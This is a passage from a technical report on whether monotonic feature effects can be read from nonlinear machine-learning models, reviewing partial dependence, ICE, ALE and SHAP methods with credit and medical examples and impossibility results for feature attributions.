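# Reading monotonic relationships from nonlinear machine-learning models, and inherently interpretable models as the remedy

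## What a monotonic relationship is and who asks for one

A predictive model turns facts about a case, called features, into a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a patient will develop a disease. The relationship between a feature and that number is monotonic if raising the feature, with everything else held fixed, either never lowers the number or never raises it. A straight-line formula always has this property. Machine-learning models such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees may or may not have it, and usually nobody can tell by looking at them.

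Loan applicants, doctors and bank supervisors all have reasons to want such a statement. An applicant expects that a higher income, all else equal, will not reduce the chance of a loan. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, count this "monotonicity rule" among the rules of thumb that experts and non-experts use to judge decisions. A doctor who consults a risk score wants to know whether a higher test reading raises the patient's predicted risk, if only to compare the score with medical knowledge. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019), in *MonoNet*, give the trust of clinicians and patients as one reason for studying monotonic relationships. Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic classification*, list medical diagnosis, bankruptcy prediction and option pricing as fields that need monotonic models. In their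 example, a higher debt ratio should never lower a company's estimated bankruptcy risk.

Bank supervisors' requirements are vaguer. Some banks in the European Union use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans, under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021) identifies two legal provisions that machine learning makes harder to satisfy. Risk drivers must contribute in line with their economic meaning, and estimates must be plausible and intuitive. After consultation, the EBA (2023) reiterated its recommendations. The European Central Bank (ECB) revised its own guide in July 2025. *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models*, by the law firm A&O Shearman (2025), reports that the ECB now expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable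 and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. None of these requirements mentions monotonicity, but a risk driver whose effect reverses for no economic reason would be hard to reconcile with any of them.

American supervisors ask for less. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes monotonicity as a governance requirement that rests on SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that letter with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which mentions interpretability measures as one way to assess a model's soundness but contains no monotonicity requirement and sets no enforceable standards. The firm demand comes from banks' own validation teams. According to the credit-scoring paper, they would reject a scorecard in which higher utilisation (the share of available credit a borrower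 has drawn) lowers the estimated risk, however well the scorecard fits the data.

Even so, hardly anyone wants a fixed direction for every feature. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) presents a model of default with ten variables, six of which had an expected direction based on subject knowledge. The paper argues that all credit models should respect such expectations where they exist, because otherwise the reasons lenders must give refused applicants would not be reasonable. The model could learn the relationships for the other four variables from the data.

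### The definition

Write x for the list of feature values that describes one case, and f(x) for the model's output. The model is monotonically increasing in feature j if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ differs from x only by a larger value of feature j,

and this holds for every such pair in the stated domain, meaning the range of inputs under discussion. Turn the sign round and the model is monotonically decreasing in that feature. For smooth functions Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give a test by calculus: the slope of f with respect to the feature must not be negative at any input.

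Because the definition uses ≤ rather than <, the output may stay flat, so a model that ignores income counts as both monotonically increasing and monotonically decreasing in income. The definition compares inputs that are alike except in income, so it doesn't determine whether rich applicants as a group score better than poor ones, who differ from them in much else. It also covers every input in the domain, including combinations of values absent from the training data. One pair of inputs in the wrong order, called a violating pair, is therefore enough to refute a claim of monotonicity, but testing a thousand pairs without finding one establishes nothing about the untested pairs.

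Lenders often convert a score into a probability with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that only rises, and then convert the probability into a yes or no with a cut-off. Neither step can reverse the order of two scores, so a monotonic relationship between an input and the score also holds for the decision. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), an Alan Turing Institute guide for the British public sector, gives an example from hiring. If candidate A did better in the exam than candidate B and the two are otherwise equal, a monotonic model cannot give B the job and reject A.

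A statement of direction has to name its feature precisely, because lenders compute many features from others. Credit bureaus, for instance, condense 24 months of balances and payments into summary figures. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* lists one of these, the slope of a borrower's utilisation over time, among those that are not monotone in the underlying exposures. Suppose a model's risk estimate rises with the slope. If two borrowers owe the same today, the one who owed more two years ago has a lower slope, so the model assigns that borrower a lower risk. The model is monotonic in the slope but violates the banker's expectation that risk rises with balances.

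Monotonicity in each feature separately also leaves out some comparisons that people care about, such as which of two features should raise the risk more. Chen and Ye give an example with two counts of late payments, those between 30 and 59 days late and those more than 60 days late. A model that adds the two effects gives a default probability of 0.5 to a borrower with one of each and 0.4 to a borrower with two of the longer kind. The model is increasing in both counts, but the first borrower would improve their score by letting the shorter arrears run on for another month. Chen and Ye call the missing property pairwise monotonicity, which means that an increase in the more serious feature should raise the risk by at least as much as the same increase in the less serious one. Monotonicity also does not make a score fair. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*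 (2026) points out that the constraint governs the direction of a feature's effect, and that error rates can still differ between groups of people.

A direction can be global or local. A global direction holds for every input in the domain, as the definition requires. A local direction holds only near one input. For example, a little more income raises the score for one applicant, given their current income and debts. An applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again may need only a local direction. The supervisor and the validation team want a global one.

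### Four functions of income and debt

Four made-up formulas illustrate the definition. In each, i is annual income and d is debt, both in thousands of dollars, and a higher score means a safer borrower.

| Function | Score | Slope in income | Slope in debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2i − 3d | 2 | −3 |
| Logarithmic | 100 ln(i) − 3d | 100/i | −3 |
| Hump-shaped | 4i − 0.01i² − 3d | 4 − 0.02i | −3 |
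| With an interaction | 2i − 5d + 0.05id | 2 + 0.05d | −5 + 0.05i |

Under the linear function, an extra $10,000 of income adds 20 points to anyone's score, so the local and global effects have the same direction and size.

The logarithmic function is nonlinear. Raising income from 20 to 40 adds about 69 points to the score, while raising it from 120 to 140 adds about 15. But the slope, 100/i, is positive at every income above zero, so more income always raises the score. Chen and Ye call this pattern a diminishing marginal effect and consider it common in practice. Applicants need to know their current income to work out how much a raise would help, but not to know whether it would.

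In the hump-shaped function, the score rises until income reaches 200 and then falls. With no debt, incomes of 200 and 300 form a violating pair because they score 400 and 300 points respectively. The local direction is upward at an income of 100 and downward at 300, so the function has no global direction unless the domain is limited to incomes of 200 or less, where it increases. A lender might have good grounds for such a curve. Freiesleben and colleagues note that exceptionally high incomes may go with volatile self-employment or irregular cash flow, which can legitimately lower the chance of repayment. A violating pair therefore disproves monotonicity, but whether the model is mistaken depends on how income actually relates to repayment.

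The last function contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The lender's data might, for example, include many high earners who borrow freely and repay on time. For an applicant with an income of 50, a rise in debt from 0 to 20 lowers the score from 100 to 50. For one with an income of 150, the same rise lifts the score from 300 to 350. Debt therefore has a clear local direction for each applicant but no global direction. The effect of income also depends on debt, since each extra thousand dollars of income adds 2 + 0.05d points, but this amount is always positive, so income has a global direction despite the interaction.

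An interaction between features always makes the direction harder to read off. The first three functions are additive because each is a sum of one term for income and one for debt. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proves that such a model is globally increasing in a feature exactly when that feature's own curve is increasing. Once a model has terms that combine two features, a feature's own curve is not enough to determine the direction. Someone who looked only at the term −5d would conclude that debt always lowers the prediction, without accounting for the interaction.

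Local directions also give applicants limited grounds for complaint. Suppose an applicant learns that, near their own case, a higher income lowers the estimated chance of repayment, and suppose the monotonicity rule applies. By the reasoning of Freiesleben and colleagues, the model must then be inaccurate somewhere in the applicant's neighbourhood, but its decision about this applicant may still be correct.

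The logarithmic function is nonlinear but monotonic, and an opaque model can be monotonic too. If a model adds up the outputs of a thousand decision trees, none of which ever lowers its output as income rises, the sum cannot fall as income rises either. Yet no one could work out by inspection what score a given applicant will receive. A simple function can also be non-monotonic, as the hump-shaped function is, even though it fits on one line and is easy to plot.

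### The thesis and its early forms

A black-box model is one whose behaviour a person cannot work out by inspecting it. Leslie puts neural networks, ensembles such as random forests, and support vector machines in this class. A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour using a separate method, for example one that changes the inputs slightly and records how the output responds. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough in form to serve as its own explanation, such as a short rule list, a small decision tree or a linear formula with few terms.

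This report examines the thesis that people who need monotonic relationships cannot get them from black-box models, that post-hoc explanations do not make up for this, and that these people should therefore use inherently interpretable models. The parts of this argument had already appeared by the end of the 2010s. In a law review article, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) named linearity, monotonicity, continuity and the number of variables as the mathematical properties that affect a model's complexity. They argued that monotonicity helps because it lets people extrapolate. Someone who knows the direction of a relationship can work out in their head which way a change would move the output, even if they can't compute the result. They treated nonintuitiveness as a separate problem, since a person may easily read the direction of a relationship but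 not see why it should hold.

Leslie's guide went further a year later. As models take in more variables and use more complicated functions, Leslie explains, the effect of any one input becomes entangled with the values of the others, and the curves of many black-box models "preclude linear and monotonic relations between their inputs and outputs". Leslie recommends using standard interpretable techniques where possible, and using black boxes only with supplementary explanation tools and after careful consideration of the risks.

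"Preclude" is too strong. Entanglement means interaction between variables, and the fourth function keeps its direction in income even though it contains an interaction. Developers can also train black-box models under a rule that forces a chosen direction. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) treats gradient boosting (a method that adds up many small decision trees) under such rules as a midpoint, more interpretable than an unconstrained black box. Leslie's own guide contains another counterexample in its discussion of human cognitive limits, a linear model with ten thousand features that loses much of its interpretability because of its size but is monotonic in every feature. It still matters that the form of an unconstrained black-box model doesn't guarantee a direction, and that finding out whether it has one takes work.

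Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that people regard linear classifiers as interpretable because anyone can see whether the output goes up or down when a predictor changes, and that interactions among features take this away in complex models. They forced monotonicity into a neural network, which gives "a certain degree of intuition" about its predictions. But their design guarantees monotonicity only from a hidden layer to the output, not from the original inputs, so an applicant still couldn't tell whether a higher income would raise or lower the output. They acknowledge that one can get only an approximate idea of how the inputs relate to the hidden layer.

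The thesis therefore combines three questions that can have different answers for the same model. The first is whether a person can read a direction from a post-hoc explanation. The second is whether someone with access to the trained model can check that a direction holds, by searching for violating pairs or proving that none exist. The third is whether a developer can build the direction in from the start, through a form that makes it visible or a training rule that enforces it. For the thousand trees above, the direction in income is certain because of how the trees were built, even if no explanation method shows it clearly.

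## What average-effect plots show about direction

To find out which way a black-box model responds to a feature, one can change that feature, hold the others fixed and record the output. The partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, does this for a whole data set and averages the results into one curve. It is still widely used. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recommend it to clinical researchers who want to see how a variable generally relates to predicted risk. American insurance commissioners expect insurers that price with tree-based models to supply plots relating each variable to the target, according to Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, advises practitioners to use such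 plots, together with curves for individual cases, to verify that a model is monotonic "on average" and across the range of its predictions. A model that is monotonic on average can still be non-monotonic for some individual cases.

### How to compute the curves

Suppose a hospital wants the partial dependence of predicted heart risk on age. An analyst takes the patients' records, changes every patient's age to 20, leaves all the other entries as they are, runs the model and averages the predictions. The analyst does the same for ages 30, 40 and so on, then joins the averages into a curve. In symbols, with n cases,

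PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, rₙ)],

where v is the chosen value of the feature and rᵢ stands for everything else in the record of case i.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) proposed plotting f(v, rᵢ) against v for each patient instead of averaging over patients. Each line is called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. If the feature has no interactions in the model, the lines differ only in height, so their average has the same shape as each line.

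*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced accumulated local effects, or ALE. The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals, such as ages 50 to 55. For each patient whose actual age is in that interval, the analyst subtracts the model's prediction at age 50 from its prediction at age 55, keeping the rest of the record unchanged. The average of these differences is the interval's local effect, and adding up the local effects from left to right gives the curve. ALE needs only two predictions per patient, regardless of the number of intervals, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

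If a model is increasing in a feature, every ICE line rises or stays flat, and so does their average, the partial dependence curve. Every difference in the ALE calculation is zero or positive, so the ALE curve cannot fall either. A dip in either curve therefore proves that the model is not increasing in that feature, at least over the inputs used for the plot. A rising curve does not prove that the model is increasing.

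### Opposite effects cancel

Suppose a model outputs x₁ when x₂ = 1 and −x₁ when x₂ = 0, and x₂ = 1 in 70% of cases. The partial dependence on x₁ at the value v is then 0.7v − 0.3v = 0.4v, a straight line with slope 0.4. The curve doesn't show that in the other 30% of cases, the output falls with slope −1 as x₁ rises. If the split is 50–50, the curve is flat, which a reader could take to mean that x₁ has no effect, although it has a strong effect in every case.

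ALE gives the same line with slope 0.4 if x₁ and x₂ are unrelated. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, list this masking of interactions as a known problem of global effect curves.

The average effect in a trained model can also hide opposite trends. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose with a feature at slope 5 in about half and fell at slope 5 in the rest, depending on the sign of a third variable. They fitted a gradient-boosting model and plotted its partial dependence on the feature. The curve suggested no meaningful relationship, while the ICE lines formed two bundles, one rising and one falling. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern with a random forest and a similar formula.

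The two averages can also differ. Apley gives the example f = x₁x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. The partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, while the ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, a U shape when the correlation is positive. The model's slope in x₁ is x₂, so the output rises with x₁ in the half of cases where x₂ is positive and falls in the rest. A reader of the flat curve would see no direction, and a reader of the U would conclude that the direction depends on x₁, when it depends only on x₂. Apley considers the choice between the two curves largely academic here, because nobody should interpret single-feature effects alone when interactions are strong.

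### Combinations that do not exist

A partial dependence plot also pairs each value of a feature with every record, including records where that value is impossible. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that in a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, the method evaluates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children. The model had no such cases in its training data, so its output for them depends on how the particular algorithm extrapolates.

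That behaviour can make an irrelevant feature appear to have a direction. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on two strongly correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. Where there were training data, the forests largely ignored the irrelevant feature. In the empty regions, predictions changed with it because each tree had to use the average of one or another distant group of cases. Apley fitted a decision tree to 200 cases in which two features rose almost together. The partial dependence curve was much too high at the low end of the first feature, so it understated that feature's upward effect, while the ALE curve was close to the truth. When Apley fitted neural networks to similar data 50 times, the ALE curves were accurate every time, but the partial dependence curves were often too inaccurate to be useful.

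Correlated features can make a partial dependence plot misleading about direction only when the model is flexible, and flexible models are the ones people most want to plot. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient, however strongly the features correlate.

How serious this is depends on which inputs the claim of monotonicity covers. A lender's model might increase with income for every applicant who could exist, yet its curve might dip because of artificial records. The dip shows that the model isn't monotonic over all combinations of values, but it doesn't show this for the realistic ones. Molnar and colleagues accept that evaluating a model outside the data can be correct for someone who wants to know how it reacts there. A validator worried about mistyped or unusual applications might want to know this.

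ALE avoids most of this, since each case moves only to the ends of its own interval. A cruder way to stay near the data is to average the model's predictions for the real cases at each value of the feature, which Apley calls a marginal plot. This loses the one guarantee that the other curves have, that a model increasing in a feature gives an increasing curve. In the linear score from the previous section, 2i − 3d, if each extra $1,000 of income comes with an extra $1,000 of debt, the average score falls by one point for each extra $1,000 of income, although the model is increasing in income. ALE subtracts two predictions for the same person, so the debt term drops out.

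Someone can also make a plot misleading on purpose. Using car-insurance and criminal-justice data, Xin and colleagues altered models so that their partial dependence curves looked neutral while almost all predictions for real cases stayed the same. A regulator who receives only the plot cannot rule out such manipulation.

### One credit feature in sixteen

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a public challenge on explainable machine learning and encouraged entrants to make their models monotonic in 16 features. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a neural network on the challenge data (9,861 cases) without constraining the direction of any feature's effect. They then trained a second, additive model to imitate the network's outputs, a technique called distillation. The additive model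 has one curve per feature, and they used these curves to describe the network's behavior.

The curve ran in the expected direction for 15 of the 16 features. The exception was the number of months since the borrower last opened a credit account. The prediction should have fallen as this number grew, but the curve rose. Partial dependence and two other methods gave the same result. Tan and colleagues then tested the network directly by setting the feature to a range of values in every sampled case. The predictions rose with the feature in about 70% of cases.

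This finding is a solid refutation, since one violating pair would have been enough and most cases contained one. However, the data also include the number of months since the borrower opened their oldest account, so some of the artificial records probably had the latest account opened before the oldest, which is impossible. Anyone following up would want to confirm the reversal using only possible values. The plots also do not show why the network learned the reversal, or whether it was a mistake.

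Tan and colleagues describe the other 15 features as monotonic "as required", but they support this only with average curves. They report the case-by-case test only for the feature that had already failed. The two-feature model above would also have passed an inspection of its average curves, even though 30% of its cases run in the wrong direction.

One of their synthetic tests began with a function in which the feature x₂ appears only as x₂³, which always rises. They then added several interactions, including x₁x₂, with every feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The distilled curve for x₂ did not change and still looked like a rising cubic, because x₁ averages zero and its effect cancels. But the slope of the new function in x₂ is 3x₂² + x₁, which is negative whenever x₁ is below −3x₂². This happens at about 19% of the inputs.

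An analyst can therefore use average-effect plots to screen every feature of any model in minutes, and a curve that runs the wrong way almost always deserves investigation. A curve that runs the right way does not establish that the effect has that direction everywhere unless the analyst already knows that the feature has no interactions, and for a black box the analyst usually doesn't know this.

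### What individual curves repair

Looking at the ICE lines instead of their average removes the cancellation. Any line that falls where it should rise contains a violating pair, and the analyst can see which case it belongs to. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to Boston-area house prices and examined the effect of the age of a neighbourhood's homes. The average curve was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. The individual lines showed that the predicted price rose with age in neighbourhoods with larger homes and fell in those with smaller ones. These effects differed between neighbourhoods by up to about 14% of the full price range.

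Padmanabhan and colleagues report a random forest that predicts heart disease from 1,189 patient records. One feature measures how far a segment of the heart trace drops during exercise. The average curve rises from a reading of −1 and levels off above 3 millimetres. Around zero, the lines for some patients are U-shaped, while others only rise. The model therefore isn't monotonic in that reading, although a doctor would have found little to object to in the average curve.

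When lines start at very different heights, a crossing or a small reversal is hard to see. Goldstein and colleagues offer two plots that help. The first shifts all the lines to start from the same point. The second shows each line's slope, so values below zero mark where the prediction falls.

ICE lines also include impossible combinations, because each line follows one person through some values that person could never have. Goldstein and colleagues mark each person's real value with a dot on the line, and a reversal near the dot is better evidence of a practical fault than one far from it.

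They also depend on how many lines the analyst draws. Hall's worked example uses eleven, for the cases with the lowest and highest predictions and for each decile between. If one case in ten ran the wrong way, eleven lines chosen at random would miss all of them about 31% of the time. Molnar and colleagues drew 200 lines in their simulation. That many would almost certainly catch a fault affecting one case in ten, but would miss one affecting one case in a thousand about 82% of the time. A computer can avoid this problem by checking the line for every case in the data set, provided that the values along each line are close enough together to catch a short dip.

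ICE lines cover only people who are in the data, however many lines are drawn. Suppose a lender has only ever served people who earn less than $100,000, and its model is the last function in the previous section's table, in which more debt lowers the score at incomes below $100,000 and raises it at incomes above that. Every ICE line for debt slopes downwards at every value of debt, so the lines appear to agree perfectly. Yet an applicant with an income of $150,000 would get a higher score for owing more. Only a search of the whole domain, or a proof about the model's formula, could have found this reversal in advance.

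## What attributions and counterfactual explanations show about direction

A refused applicant, or a doctor with one patient, more often gets a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation than a set of curves. A feature attribution gives each feature a number meant to show its contribution to one prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. People readily take both to show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the prediction. The clinical study *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19* explains its SHAP values, a type of feature attribution, with the sentence "Positive SHAP indicates that the feature increases risk". Another, *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment*, reads negative values as a protective effect.

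### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP values are the best-known attributions. They use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

To compute them, take any group J of features. Keep the applicant's own values for the features in J, draw the values of all the others from the data, and call the model's average output v(J). With no features in the group, v is the average prediction. With one feature, it is that feature's partial dependence at the applicant's value, and with all of them, it is the applicant's own prediction. The SHAP value of feature j is then

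Φⱼ = sum over all groups J without j of [|J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J and j) − v(J)],

where d is the number of features and |J| is the size of the group. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature j joins the group. The first is a weight, the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of J come before j. A SHAP value is therefore the average change that feature j makes when the features join one at a time in random order.

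SHAP values always add up to the gap they divide:

Φ₁ + … + Φ_d = f(x) − average of f.

This property, called completeness, makes SHAP attractive for explaining one prediction, but attributions that add up correctly don't show which way the output would move if a feature changed.

Even in a linear model, the sign of a feature's SHAP value can be the opposite of the feature's direction. Take the score from the first section, 2i − 3d, and suppose applicants have an average income of 80 and an average debt of 20, so the average score is 100. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 scores 70. The SHAP value of income is 2 × (50 − 80) = −60, and that of debt is −3 × (10 − 20) = +30, which together account for the 30-point gap. Yet more income would raise this applicant's score, and more debt would lower it. The SHAP values have the opposite signs because the applicant's income and debt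 are both below average.

In a linear model, a reader who knows a feature's average can tell from its attribution whether the score rises or falls with that feature. For example, if a below-average income has a negative attribution, the score rises with income. This inference no longer works when the model is nonlinear.

### Two functions with misleading attributions

Suppose a model has one feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its output is f(x) = 4x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.5. The average output is 2/3. At x = 0.6 the output is 0.96, so the attribution to x is 0.96 − 0.67 = +0.29. But the slope at that point is 4 − 8x = −0.8, and raising x to 0.7 lowers the output to 0.84.

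The sign of the attribution matches the direction for exactly half of all inputs. Correcting for whether x is above or below its average lowers the share to about 42%. The attribution compares the output at one point with an average over the whole range, whereas the direction depends on the outputs just beside that point.

The second function is f = x₁x₂, where the two features are independent and have averages μ₁ and μ₂. There are only two orders in which the features can join. If x₁ comes first, it changes the average output by (x₁ − μ₁)μ₂. If it comes second, it changes the output by (x₁ − μ₁)x₂. The SHAP value is the mean of the two:

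Φ₁ = ½(x₁ − μ₁)(μ₂ + x₂).

If μ₂ = 1 and a person has x₂ = −0.5, then Φ₁ = ¼(x₁ − μ₁), which rises with x₁, while the prediction is −0.5x₁, which falls. If x₁ goes up by 2, its own attribution goes up by 0.5, the attribution of x₂ goes down by 1.5, and the prediction drops by 1. SHAP assigns the drop to x₂ although only x₁ changed. For anyone with x₂ between −1 and 0, the attribution of x₁ and the prediction move in opposite directions as x₁ changes. The factor of ½ comes from SHAP dividing an interaction equally between the two features, as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains. *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (2023) derives the SHAP values for any regression with two-way interactions, so an analyst can do the same calculation for those models.

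The popular SHAP dependence plot shows one dot per case, with a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use a model of heart disease to show how the plot can mislead. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. Across the data set, the dots rise with age and reach zero at around 53, so a doctor might conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. For one patient in their example, the dots of the 50 most similar patients also seem to rise with age, but the prediction fell when they raised that patient's age and kept the rest of the record fixed.

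The dots show only the attribution for age, but a change in age can also change the attributions of other features. Among these patients, the SHAP value for chest pain during exercise ranges from 0.3 to 0.5, so it must depend on something besides the chest pain, possibly age. In another neighbourhood, patients of nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. In additive models, each attribution depends only on its own feature, so changing one feature leaves the other attributions unchanged, and the dots trace that feature's true curve.

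### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models, there is no reliable way to read a feature's direction from attributions, whether by their sign or by any other rule. Their result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function stood alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the case in question.

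The question of direction can be treated as a statistical test. A user sees the attributions for one case and must choose between two hypotheses: near this case, the output rises with feature j, or it falls. A rule for choosing is scored on its specificity, the lowest probability over all rising models that it answers "rising", and its sensitivity, the lowest probability over all falling models that it answers "falling". Guessing gives a total of 1, whether by coin toss (0.5 on each) or by always answering "rising" (1 and 0). The theorem states that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can exceed that total.

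The proof constructs two models with the same attribution, one rising near x and the other falling. With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution as f(x) minus the average output. Changing either model outside a small interval around x can give it any average output, and therefore any attribution, without changing its behaviour near x. For several features, the proof uses a model that depends only on feature j, and linearity guarantees that the attribution carries over.

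A class is "rich enough" if it contains every function that has the chosen behaviour near x and is made of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU activation, which build their output from straight pieces, meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them SHAP and the other common methods recover the model's behaviour. The data must also include some values of the feature outside the small interval, which they nearly always do.

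The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that attributions are also unreliable for models trained on real data. The first is a calculation for the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that if xⁿ averages between ½ and 1, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models. That condition isn't quite sufficient. If n is 2 and the reference value is always 0.8, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the models. The conclusion does hold if x also averages zero, as standardised features do.

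Experimental evidence comes from Bilodeau and colleagues, who trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular data sets (one on credit approvals) and three image data sets. For 20 test cases per data set, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, kept the others fixed, and recorded whether the average output was higher above the current value or below it. They then checked how well the attributions predicted this. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on small tables can be quite simple, which makes their slopes a better guide.

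Their own yardstick was more direct than any of the methods it judged. It took 20 runs of the model per feature, whereas the settings they list for SHAP imply up to 50,000 runs per case. They recommend this kind of direct querying as the remedy, and for a related question, whether the output responds to a feature at all, they prove how many queries it takes. If the model's slope never exceeds a known limit L, and one wants to detect a response of at least ε within a distance δ, then n random queries detect it with a probability of at least

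1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never raise a false alarm. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 92% after five queries. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and for ten features they estimate about 20,000 queries. An applicant's question about income alone is therefore cheap for the lender to answer.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) describes a guarantee for baseline Shapley, a version of SHAP that compares the case with a single reference input. If the model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's attribution never falls either. But readers must already know the direction of the feature's effect to rely on this guarantee.

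*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some continuous models, even an attribution method designed to point applicants towards a helpful change cannot always do so while varying smoothly from one person to the next. For example, if a model approves incomes below 40 or above 60, the best advice is to go down for someone at 45 and up for someone at 55. An attribution that varies smoothly must be zero at some income between them, where it gives no advice even though a change in either direction could lead to approval. In a model that is monotonic in income, the helpful direction never switches.

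### When an explanation rules anything out

Lenders often use ensembles of decision trees, whose outputs consist of flat steps. The impossibility theorem as written doesn't cover these ensembles, because its richness condition requires sloping pieces. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for trees with a different argument in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. The paper first appeared in 2025, and its November 2026 revision uses a new definition of when an explanation is informative.

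The definition starts with the class of functions the recipient considers possible before seeing the prediction, for example all decision trees. The prediction for their own case rules out every function that gives a different output there. The explanation may also rule out functions that agree on the prediction but would have produced a different explanation. On a random sample of other inputs, the remaining functions can produce a certain set of output patterns. The explanation is informative if, with some positive probability over the sample, it makes this set smaller than the prediction alone does. If the set stays the same for practically every sample of any size, the explanation is uninformative, and the recipient knows no more about how the model treats anyone else than they knew from the prediction alone.

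Any statement of direction is about inputs other than the one being explained, so an uninformative explanation can't support one. An informative explanation may not support one either, because it only has to exclude a single pattern of outputs to count as informative, and that pattern may have nothing to do with direction.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative on decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can put each point of any finite sample in its own tiny box, away from the points that SHAP uses, and give it any output. The SHAP values for one case therefore don't restrict the tree's outputs on the sample.

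Shallow trees lack this freedom. A tree of depth K applies at most K tests before giving an output, so it has at most 2ᴷ leaves and 2ᴷ different outputs, or eight at depth 3. Once the points in a sample occupy every leaf, the tree cannot be adjusted further to match arbitrary SHAP values, so the SHAP values exclude some patterns.

The guarantee weakens quickly as trees get deeper. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, and the argument needs a sample of about that size. A gradient-boosting model may contain hundreds of small trees, and their sum is equivalent to a single tree that may be as deep as all their depths added together. SHAP would formally count as informative about such a model, but only with samples larger than anyone could collect. Günther and colleagues accept that being informative is only a minimum requirement and leave open how much information a practical application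 needs.

They also prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value is the exact height of its curve at the applicant's value, relative to the curve's average. If the curve can jump anywhere, this height doesn't limit the height at the next value. Additive models therefore make directions easier to read only if the reader can see the whole curve.

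Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a flexible enough function can satisfy any finite number of them by adjustments on tiny parts of its domain. This holds when a user rules out only functions that the explanations make impossible. Günther and colleagues suggest that future work might let a user rule out functions that are merely improbable, which is closer to how an analyst learns from a plot with a thousand dots.

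The slope of the model at the applicant's own input is the local direction by definition. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the slope always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the change is small enough. Günther and colleagues show that this change may have to be very small. One slope and one prediction determine a linear function, but after adding wiggles too small to matter for any score, the slope at a given point can take any value and is uninformative about every other point. In a decision tree, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction.

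### Advice to save more

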